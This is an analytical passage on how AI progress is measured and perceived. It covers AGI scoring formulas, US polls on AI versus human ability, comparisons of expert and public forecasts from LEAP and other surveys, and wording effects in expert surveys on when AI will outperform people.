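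| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The paper specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time and companies can't simply train their models on the answers. The drawback is that two careful graders may reach different totals. The top of the scale is also higher than the definition suggests, because according to the paper, 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies.

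Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. Within those abilities, they gave 1 point to planning, meaning working out a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and 1 point to moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. An employer would be unlikely to value these two skills equally, but the researchers say they want to measure human-like cognition, not economic value.

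Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can earn 9 points for speed even if it cannot retain anything new between sessions, and asks whether such a system should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They offer the total for convenience and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside it.

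A total score summarizes people's abilities better than it summarizes an AI system's. People who do well on one mental ability tend to do well on the others, so a single number loses relatively little information. AI systems have much more uneven abilities, so two systems that both score 57% could be good at very different things.

### How much depends on the formula

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, kept the ten marks and changed only the way of combining them. An ordinary average lets full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in memory. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

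AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Each *s* is the mark for one ability. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities pull the result down more. At *p* = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten marks multiplied together. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results from *p* = 1 to *p* = −1.

For GPT-5, the ordinary average is 58%, the geometric mean is 16% and the preferred measure is 24%. Fourati's 58% is one point higher than the figure now in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4 gets 27%, 0% and 7% on the same three measures. The same test results therefore put GPT-5 either past the halfway mark or less than a quarter of the way along, depending on the measure.

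The stricter numbers also depend on arbitrary choices. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with 0.0001%. That choice largely determines the 16% result. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39%, and with a floor a hundred times smaller than Fourati's, it would be about 10%. No test could distinguish between these floors, because each represents a model that failed every memory task.

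Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak evidence because other tests would support other numbers, and GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics in the profile that Fourati uses.

The formula also determines which improvements look important. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage instead of 0%, with nothing else changed. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, to 61%, while the geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%.

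### Is a model with 57% more than halfway there?

Khoja, who co-authored the definition, and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). The description matches its score, but the score doesn't measure how much work remains. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacks, 23 are for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it scored no higher than GPT-4. Much of its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from mathematics, reasoning and the addition of images and sound.

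Khoja and Hiscott therefore judge each gap by the kind of advance it needs. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of them. For example, GPT-5 loses retrieval points for hallucinating, but Anthropic's models already did much better on this than OpenAI's. They think memory storage needs a breakthrough, but one no bigger than the step to the first reasoning models in 2024. If they are wrong and memory storage needs a change as fundamental as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, its 10 points could take longer to gain than the first 57.

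Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at that pace it would reach 95% in September 2028. This adds little support to the forecast, because the extrapolation assumes that a point for memory storage is as easy to gain as a point for mathematics. In a later note, Khoja reported being more confident in the forecast after seeing newer models.

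In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model that is more than a year old. Even striking progress in mathematics since then could not raise the AGI score, because GPT-5 already had 10 points out of 10 in that area. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as AGI Society notes. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then helped to formalise and verify it.

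## Where does the public think AI stands?

Pollsters usually ask the public whether AI is better than people, worse or about the same, and rarely ask for a percentage or a level on a scale. YouGov polls volunteers from an online panel and weights their answers to match the population. In 2026, it asked American adults this question in three ways.

In July, YouGov asked how AI's ability to think compares with the average person's. About six weeks earlier, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked whether AI is "currently able to think and reason better or worse than humans". In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked how capable AI is now at 22 tasks, "compared to people who do these things professionally". The table shows five of those tasks.

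| Dates (2026) | Sample | Comparison | AI better | Same | AI worse | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 July | 1,110 | The average person, at thinking | 33% | 25% | 29% | 13% |
| 29 May–1 June | 1,604 | Humans, at thinking and reasoning | 17% | 21% | 43% | 19% |
| 31 March–2 April | 1,099 | Professionals, at translating | 47% | 20% | 19% | 14% |
| | | Professionals, at creating software | 34% | 20% | 24% | 23% |
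| | | Professionals, at diagnosing illness | 22% | 21% | 38% | 18% |
| | | Professionals, at driving | 14% | 16% | 54% | 16% |
| | | Professionals, at writing novels | 13% | 20% | 51% | 17% |

(The 13% for July is what the other three answers leave over.)

The share who rated AI above people was almost twice as high in July as at the start of June. The July question compared AI with "the average person", a lower bar than the earlier question's "humans", which may make people think of someone like Einstein. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because a much higher bar made almost no difference in July. When the comparison was with the average college professor, 30% still said that AI thinks better and 29% that it thinks worse. The word "reason" in the earlier question doesn't explain the gap either, because in July 33% thought AI better than people at questions that need complex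 reasoning, and 28% thought it worse. Opinion may have shifted in those six weeks, or the surrounding questions may have affected the answers. The two polls had different samples, so nobody can isolate the cause.

The July respondents also compared AI with named people, and their answers reflected what they thought of the person. While 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 19% said it thinks worse, the figures for Barack Obama were 37% and 27%. Republicans generally rated AI higher than Democrats did, except when the comparison was with Trump, JD Vance or Elon Musk. When respondents compared AI with themselves, more said it thinks better than said it thinks worse.

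### Task by task

Each person in the spring poll compared AI with professionals on a random 15 of the 22 tasks, which gives roughly 750 answers per task. More people called AI better than worse on only four tasks: translating, creating software, predicting the weather and recommending content. Counting "about equal" in AI's favour raises the number to seven by adding scientific research, medical diagnosis and stock-market prediction. People rated AI lowest on making complex ethical decisions (58% said it was worse) and judging court cases (57%).

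YouGov then asked the same question about "a decade from now", and the answers hardly changed. On average across the 22 tasks, 23% expected AI to be better than professionals, compared with 19% who said it is better now. The share rose most for medical diagnosis, from 22% to 31%, and fell slightly for translation, from 47% to 45%.

Taken literally, these answers mean that most Americans expect ten more years of development to make little difference to how AI compares with professionals. They may believe this, but it would be surprising given how quickly AI has changed. Some respondents may instead have been saying whether they would want a machine to do the job, which would explain the very low ratings for ethics and therapy. Others may have repeated their first answers to save effort, since they had to give 30 ratings in a row.

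Ratings of the present have also changed slowly. YouGov asked Americans the same question about ten of these tasks in August 2025. On average, 21% said AI was better, compared with 23% in spring 2026. For driving, the share fell from 16% to 14%.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, has similar results over a longer period. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI does worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those points went to "about as well" and few to "better". Helping students with homework was the only task on which the "better" share grew, from 26% to 29%. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Most people have no reason to follow test results, so public ratings did not need to rise in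 step with that score, but they clearly respond to something that changes more slowly than the technology.

### Whether AI will ever surpass people

Pollsters also ask about the future, because a person who thinks AI is worse than people today may still expect it to overtake them. Questions about the future can hide what people know about the present. In *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), a single question dated 21 November, YouGov asked whether AI will solve problems "that the best human mathematicians can't". Someone who had read about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and someone who had only heard that computers are good at sums would both say yes.

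A series of small, privately funded polls measured more directly whether people think superhuman AI is possible. In mid-2025, respondents read a description of it, and 25% thought it would ever be possible. About half a year later, 35% gave that answer to the same question. The remaining 65% don't necessarily all think it is impossible, since many people chose "not sure" on other questions in the series.

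Outsiders cannot check the polls' methods because the polling company's terms forbid customers to publish results under its name. Each poll surveyed only 200 to 500 people who answer online surveys for gift cards, with responses weighted to match census figures. Chance alone could produce a difference of about nine points between two polls of 200 people, or about six between two polls of 500, and more once the weighting is taken into account. The ten-point rise is therefore probably real, but the true change could easily have been five points or fifteen.

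A survey of Americans published in 2019 seems to show a far more confident public. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe wrote the study for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Its chapter on forecasts, *High-level machine intelligence*, defines the term as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each one. Respondents gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving within ten years.

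The public thought this milestone more likely than not within a decade, yet years later only a quarter believed superhuman AI would ever be possible. The milestones differ, because a machine that beats the median person at each task need not be superhuman. The answer formats probably matter too. People with no idea can tick "not sure" if a question has that option, but if it asks for a probability, they are likely to answer somewhere near 50%. A figure of 54% could therefore come from a public that confidently expects the milestone or from one that mostly has no idea.

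### Why "too fast" is not a rating of the stage

The most widely reported figure on public opinion of AI progress in autumn 2026 came from a question about pace. In a poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, ran the poll from 24 to 28 September with adults from a randomly selected panel.

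People who say AI is moving too fast are comparing its speed with the speed they would like. Two people who agree about how quickly AI is improving will give different answers if one wants regulation to catch up and the other worries about falling behind China. Neither answer shows how advanced the respondent thinks AI is now, since someone could think that AI is still far below human ability and that companies are rushing it into schools and hospitals.

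People who say AI is developing "too fast" do not seem to mean that it is already very advanced. The June poll asked the same people about both AI's pace and its present ability. In that poll, 48% of adults under 45 rated AI's thinking as equal to or better than that of humans, compared with 31% of older adults (YouGov, 2026). Yet the younger group was also more likely to find the pace about right, by 28% to 18%. Republicans likewise rated AI's present ability higher than Democrats did in June, but in the AP-NORC poll 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats.

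Answers about pace can also change within weeks, when the technology has had little time to change. When YouGov asked a similar question in early May, 71% said AI was moving too fast. The June figure, about three weeks later, was 65%. Some of the drop may be due to chance or a difference in wording, but none of it can be due to AI becoming less advanced.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, an answer that depends on what they had expected. In September, the university's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% wanted AI companies in the US to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. These answers are useful to legislators, but the translation and driving questions give more information about how capable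 the public thinks AI is.

### Use, familiarity and words

Many people who rate AI have little experience of it. In YouGov's spring poll, 26% said they never used AI tools and another 17% used them less than once a month, while 18% used them every day. But NORC (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives grew from 15% in April 2025 to 21% that November.

In the July poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to call it better than humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. Using a good system may raise people's opinion of AI, but people who already think AI is good also have more reason to use it. A poll taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

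Gallup found that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, but the share who think it outperforms people has changed little. Self-assessed knowledge varies with age. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, more than half of respondents aged 55 and over said they had only a basic understanding.

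People who don't use AI learn about it mainly from the news, but a striking story doesn't necessarily change many minds. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

The terms in a question also matter, because the public does not use them as researchers do. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that she keeps jargon out of survey questions when respondents would find it hard to follow. "Has AGI arrived?" contains such jargon, so a pollster is more likely to ask whether AI thinks better than people do.

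In GovAI's *Appendix C*, Zhang and Dafoe showed each randomly chosen group one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten applications used it. The answers depended on the term for every application except social robots.

One of the longest-running polling series on the subject asks about "robots", which makes it hard to know what machines respondents have in mind. Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) documents the series, for which YouGov has polled just over 1,000 Americans twice a year since January 2021. Respondents can agree that "most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans", that robots will be able to do so in the future, or that they never will. They can also choose "none of these" or "don't know". Someone who thinks a chatbot is cleverer than most people might reject the first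 statement because most robots are vacuum cleaners and factory arms. In Britain, YouGov once found that 21% thought robots had already overtaken human intelligence, 38% thought they would in time and 20% doubted they ever would.

### Counting the people who don't know

People seem to find it much easier to say whether they like AI than to say how good it is. Between 13% and 25% of respondents in YouGov's spring poll were unsure how AI compares with professionals, depending on the task, while only 4% were unsure how they felt about advances in AI. Uncertainty about AI's abilities was lowest for customer service and translation, which many people have seen AI do, and highest for writing legislation and predicting the stock market. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June whether the US or China was more advanced in AI, 33% were not sure.

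How analysts treat "don't know" answers can change the headline. In the June poll, 43% said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, and 19% didn't know. Excluding the "don't knows" raises the 43% to 53% (43 out of 81), so "fewer than half of Americans" becomes "most Americans with an opinion". Both statements are correct, but readers may take the second to describe everybody.

Leaving out people who gave no rating also excludes a larger share of older adults than younger ones. About 22% of those aged 45 and over gave no rating, compared with about 14% of younger adults, calculated by adding up the published answers for each age group. A result based only on people who gave a rating therefore gives younger adults, who rate AI higher, more weight than their share of the population.

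Polls that record almost no unsure answers have a different problem, which is that they may count people with no firm view as having one. In AP-NORC's question about the pace of AI, the three main answers add up to 99%. In the Economist/YouGov version, 65% said "too quickly", 22% "about the right pace" and 1% "too slowly", while 12% said they didn't know. The "too fast" share is nearly the same in both polls. AP-NORC's shares for "about right" and "too slow" are five and seven points higher, which adds up to the 12% who didn't know in the other poll. The polls were four months apart and recruited people differently, so the match may be a coincidence. But it would also fit if people with no firm view, when pressed to choose, mostly avoid "too fast" because it sounds like a complaint.

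## How far apart are experts and the public on the same questions?

Opinion polls and expert surveys rarely use the same questions, so a difference between their results may come from the people or from the questions. For a fair comparison, both groups must answer the same question, with the same background information, at about the same time. LEAP regularly makes such comparisons, and a study of AI's economic effects did so between October 2025 and February 2026. In both projects, the size of the gap between experts and the public depends heavily on the question, and disagreement within each group is often larger than the gap between them.

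### When AI will do a day's work

In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists estimated when an AI system would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

The groups hardly differed about the near future. Their median forecasts of the time horizon at the end of 2026 were all between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The public's two medians imply a sudden slowdown. The time horizon would double from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, then take about ten years to reach 8 hours, which is only another 1.4 doublings. The experts' medians imply a milder slowdown, with the last 1.2 doublings taking three or four years.

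These medians come from separate questions, so few people may hold exactly this pair of views. Many members of the public may expect progress to stall. Others may have answered "in about ten years" because the milestone sounded distant, without checking this against their forecast for 2026. If so, part of the seven-year gap would reflect differences in forecasting experience more than differences in beliefs about AI.

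### When a majority will agree that AGI exists

The same survey also asked about AGI, which it defined strictly. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison uses human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise if professionals later improve with AI's help.

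Panelists estimated the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's post gives no figure for the public on this question.

The post's heading presents 2050 as the experts' median forecast, but that year already assumes that the majority will form. Allowing for the 20% chance that it won't, the probability of AGI by 2050 is

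0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Supposing that AGI happens, experts give a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. If the chance that it ever happens is 80%, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50/0.80 = 62.5%, in about 2057. This figure is rough because it treats the medians of many people as one person's beliefs.

The three-year gap between experts and superforecasters is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty. Assuming AGI arrives, the experts give a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

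### Forecasts for 2030

LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, allow a comparison across many more topics. Murphy and colleagues report these median forecasts for 2030:

| Outcome in 2030 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 20% | 12% |
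| Physics papers that mention current AI methods in the abstract | 32% | 27% |
| The same for materials science | 37% | 30% |
| The same for medicine | 37% | 30% |

The public's median is lower than the experts' in every row, but the relative gap varies. The public's figure is just over half the experts' for work hours and more than four-fifths for scientific papers, although Murphy and colleagues write in their summary that the public expects only two-thirds as much use of AI in science as experts do.

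On drug discovery, experts gave lower forecasts than the public for 2027 but higher ones for 2040. Asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI, the public gave a median of 2.5% for 2027 and experts gave 1.6%. There was no detectable difference for 2030. For 2040, the public said 15%, experts 25% and superforecasters 45%. One expert explained that drugs typically take more than ten years to get through approval. Someone who knows this will expect very little by 2027 and perhaps a great deal by 2040, so knowledge of the drug industry could explain the reversal without any disagreement about AI.

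Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts about mathematics research. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 therefore came sooner than most people in any of the three groups expected.

The public was also slightly more inclined than experts to expect "rapid progress" when LEAP described three broad scenarios for 2030, so it doesn't consistently expect less of AI than experts do. It doesn't always expect more on questions about AI as a whole either. On the Technological Richter Scale, the public expected clearly less impact by 2040 than the experts did.

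### How big the gap is

Murphy and colleagues examined 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. The public predicted significantly less progress than experts in 71% and significantly more in 21%, and there was no detectable difference in 9%. *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the project, sums this up by saying experts predict "much faster AI progress" than the public.

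The 71% measures how often the public's forecasts were lower, not how much lower they were. The panel had about 1,400 members of the public, enough for a statistical test to detect quite small differences. The 68 forecasts also come from only 14 questions, each with several dates or percentiles, so one disagreement can count many times.

Murphy and colleagues also report a measure of size called Cliff's delta. Take one expert and one member of the public at random, and call their forecasts *E* and *M*. Then

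δ = P(*E* > *M*) − P(*E* < *M*)

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to give higher forecasts, and a delta of 1 means that every expert's forecast is higher than every member of the public's. For the 68 forecasts together, delta is 0.16. If we pair each expert with each member of the public and ignore ties, the expert predicts faster progress in 58% of pairs. The difference is real, but someone who saw only the two forecasts in a pair would often guess wrongly which was the expert's.

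Experts and superforecasters also look further apart by this measure than by the significance test. The test found the two groups statistically indistinguishable in 69% of forecasts, compared with 9% for experts and the public, but with only 60 superforecasters it misses differences that it would find in a bigger group. Delta is 0.098 between experts and superforecasters, and only about 1.6 times as large between experts and the public. On driverless cars, the median forecast for 2030 was 20% among experts, 12% among the public and 8% among superforecasters, so the public was closer to the experts than the superforecasters were.

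### Disagreement within each group

A quarter of LEAP's experts said generative AI would assist at most 9% of US work hours in 2030, and another quarter said at least 30%. The public's median of 10% lies between those figures. When Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' forecasts, including each person's own uncertainty, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points. Disagreement between experts accounted for 47% of the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 22 × √0.47, or about 15 points. That is nearly twice the 8-point gap between the experts' median and the public's.

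Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, each person's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in experts' answers and 37% of the variation in the public's. Most of the variation among the public therefore came from people disagreeing with one another.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared the groups on AI capability as a whole. Their sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

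- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It didn't have to be in use already. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match.

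The public gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 18.1%, compared with 14.0% from economists and 12.6% from superforecasters. For the slow scenario, the averages were 40.8%, 38.6% and 45.0%. The ranges within each group are far wider than these differences. The table shows the middle half of each group's answers, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
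|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI experts | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| Public | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

The average economist and the average member of the public are about 2 points apart on the slow scenario, while the middle half of economists' answers spans 43 points. Someone's group is therefore a very poor guide to their answer. The public's higher figure for rapid progress may also be weak evidence of a real difference, because people with no idea might give each scenario a one-third chance, and a few such people would raise the group's average for the least likely scenario.

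Karger and colleagues also tested whether people disagree about AI's economic effects because they expect different capabilities. They divided the variance in economists' forecasts of 2030 GDP growth into four parts. The economists' own uncertainty made up about 84% of the total, disagreement about how much the economy would grow in a given scenario made up 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would occur made up only 0.3%.

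The economists disagree a good deal about how capable AI will be in 2030, as the table shows, but they mostly think that it will make a modest difference to growth by then. Their median growth forecast rises only from 2.0% a year in the slow scenario to 3.3% in the rapid one. The 0.3% doesn't show that they agree about capability, because disagreement about the scenario counts in this calculation only if it changes the growth forecast. Karger and colleagues also note that two people may picture different abilities under the same label, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics.

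### Expecting more and expecting better

People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about whether it will do any good. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next twenty years, compared with 42.0% of the public.

The gap between experts and the public over AI's effects varies with the kind of effect, so their disagreement about capability can't fully explain it. Among experts, 72.7% thought that AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. But though the experts expect AI to advance faster, similar shares of both groups (68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public) thought that it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Only 50.9% of superforecasters thought so, although they expected the eight-hour milestone even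 sooner than the experts did.

LEAP's tenth survey, apparently the latest with published results, asked panelists to make forecasts assuming slow AI progress by 2030, and then assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. The public and superforecasters also expected fewer deaths after rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. All the groups were given the same assumptions about AI progress, so doubts about AI's capabilities can't easily explain the smaller margin. Several forecasters argued that poverty and weak health systems cause many of these deaths, so new treatments alone would not prevent them.

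Experts and the public can differ widely on policy even when their forecasts are nearly the same. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% in 2030 and the median member of the public 2.4%. Yet 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists.

Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of experts and the public is also mainly about how beneficial people expect AI to be. Murphy and colleagues point out that it asked for opinions about AI's impact over the next twenty years, not forecasts of anything measurable, so it provides little evidence about whether experts or the public expect more capable AI.

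### Which experts?

LEAP's results would change little if it surveyed only one kind of expert. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff in pairs on each of the 68 forecasts. They found significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Each group has only 68 to 119 members, so the tests could have missed moderate differences. Still, the results don't fit the common idea that economists are sceptical about AI progress and people in the industry are enthusiastic.

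The choice of experts matters more for questions about AI's economic effects. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median AI expert in the study by Karger and colleagues expected annual economic growth of 5.3% in 2050, while the median economist expected 3.5%. The public's median was 4.5%, which makes the public look more optimistic than economists but less optimistic than AI experts.

LEAP's experts seem to differ from the public by seven years on the eight-hour question, and from some heads of AI companies by decades. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The comparison with Altman is loose because he was not answering LEAP's question or using its definition.

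Another problem is that the experts who take part may not represent those invited. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Weighting the economists' answers for experience and continent had little effect on the main results, but the samples of AI experts were too small to weight.

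### Which public?

LEAP's figures may understate the gap between experts and ordinary Americans, because its unusually committed public panelists may follow AI more closely than most people. LEAP also provides background information beside each question, which ordinary polls don't, and this probably brings the two groups' answers closer together.

Murphy and colleagues checked whether the public's forecasts are lower because people answered carelessly or misunderstood the questions. They took 832 members of the public who had earlier forecast 24 near-term events, such as the closing price of Meta's shares on a given day, and compared the AI forecasts of the more accurate half with those of the less accurate half. The two groups showed no detectable difference on half of the 68 AI forecasts. The more accurate group predicted less progress on 28% of the forecasts and more on 22%.

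The more accurate half of the forecasters was not consistently closer to the experts, as we would expect if carelessness explained the gap. On driverless cars, for instance, the more accurate forecasters tended to predict slower progress, which put them further from the experts' median. But even the less accurate half had completed a demanding project, so this comparison is weak evidence about people who would never join one.

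Superforecasters qualified through their forecasting accuracy, not their knowledge of AI, yet on average their answers are closer to the experts' than the public's are. This suggests that practice and effort explain part of the gap between experts and the public. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. But effort can't be the whole explanation, since the superforecasters gave the lowest forecast of the three groups for driverless cars and the highest for AI-discovered drugs.

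### The 2012 finding of no difference

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied published predictions about when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If that were right, there would be little reason to ask AI researchers when it will arrive.

The finding rested on a misread spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how each prediction was reached. It seems to have marked predictions by experts who gave no further reasons and predictions by other people who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. The column marked 62 of the 95 predictions, and the paper reported the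 same number of "experts". Armstrong and Sotala both accepted that there had been a mistake.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each had predictions in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups. Such overlaps made up only a little over 10% of the data, but they show how poorly the column separated experts from everyone else.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

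| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In the corrected data, people outside these fields expected human-level AI later than researchers did. LEAP found a gap in the same direction for eight-hour software tasks. But the percentages fit a total of only 58 predictions, with eight in the last row, so the 50% there would be four people. The predictions were also not answers to the same question, since the collection drew on statements made in different places, for different purposes and in different decades.

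## How much does the wording of the milestone change the answer?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks in two ways when machines will outdo people at everything, and the answers differ by about seventy years, the largest known wording effect in expert surveys about AI. One version asks about tasks, and defines high-level machine intelligence as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asks about jobs, and defines full automation of labour as arriving when, for "any occupation", machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both versions tell respondents to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

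The answers are forecasts. Grace and colleagues give the years in which the combined forecast reached a 10% and a 50% chance:

| Survey | 10%, every task | 10%, any occupation | 50%, every task | 50%, any occupation | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

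(The text of the journal version has 2136 instead of 2138 for 2016.)

By comparison, the 50% date for tasks moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 50% date by more than five times either amount.

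The gap is much smaller at the 10% point, where it was ten years in 2023, but the ratio between the two forecasts is about the same. Counting from 2023, respondents gave the occupations milestone a 10% chance within 14 years and a 50% chance within 93, compared with 4 and 24 years for the other milestone. The occupations forecasts were therefore between three and a half and four times as long at both points.

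AI Impacts has also published results from the 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought". Earlier dates would not necessarily mean that answers to the two versions differ less. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and full automation was still forecast to be about four times as far away.

### Why the occupations date should not be later

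If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that beat people at every task also beat them at every occupation. Full automation of labour should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. For any year *t*,

P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(high-level machine intelligence by *t*)

The occupations version (full automation) refers to the work of an occupation as "the task" and requires only that machines able to do it could be built, whereas the tasks version (high-level machine intelligence) requires machines that can do the work. By these definitions, a group that gives high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 should give full automation at least a 50% chance by the same year. But in the 2023 survey, full automation didn't reach 50% until 2116.

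People can reject the view that jobs are bundles of tasks, and Grace and colleagues allow that respondents may see the two as less closely connected. Someone in a job has to decide what needs doing, notice when a step has gone wrong and answer for the result. A hospital might have machines that cut more precisely than any surgeon, read scans better and write better notes, and still need somebody to combine their work into an operation.

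Respondents may not have counted deciding and noticing as tasks, although "every task" in the definition can fairly be read to include them. The survey's list of 39 tasks includes folding laundry and playing new levels of Angry Birds, which suggests that AI researchers are used to "task" meaning something short and well defined. A researcher who reads the word this way can give full automation a much later date without contradiction.

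The researchers' forecasts for single tasks suggest that their forecast for "every task" was too early. In 2023, they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem within 27 years, three years later than their date for machines doing every task better than people. Their date for publishable new theorems was 22 years away, which leaves two years for everything harder. Different respondents answered the different questions, and some may not have thought of famous unsolved problems as work that "human workers" do. But mathematicians are human workers, and it is hard to see how someone who had such a problem in mind could expect machines to be better at every task before solving it.

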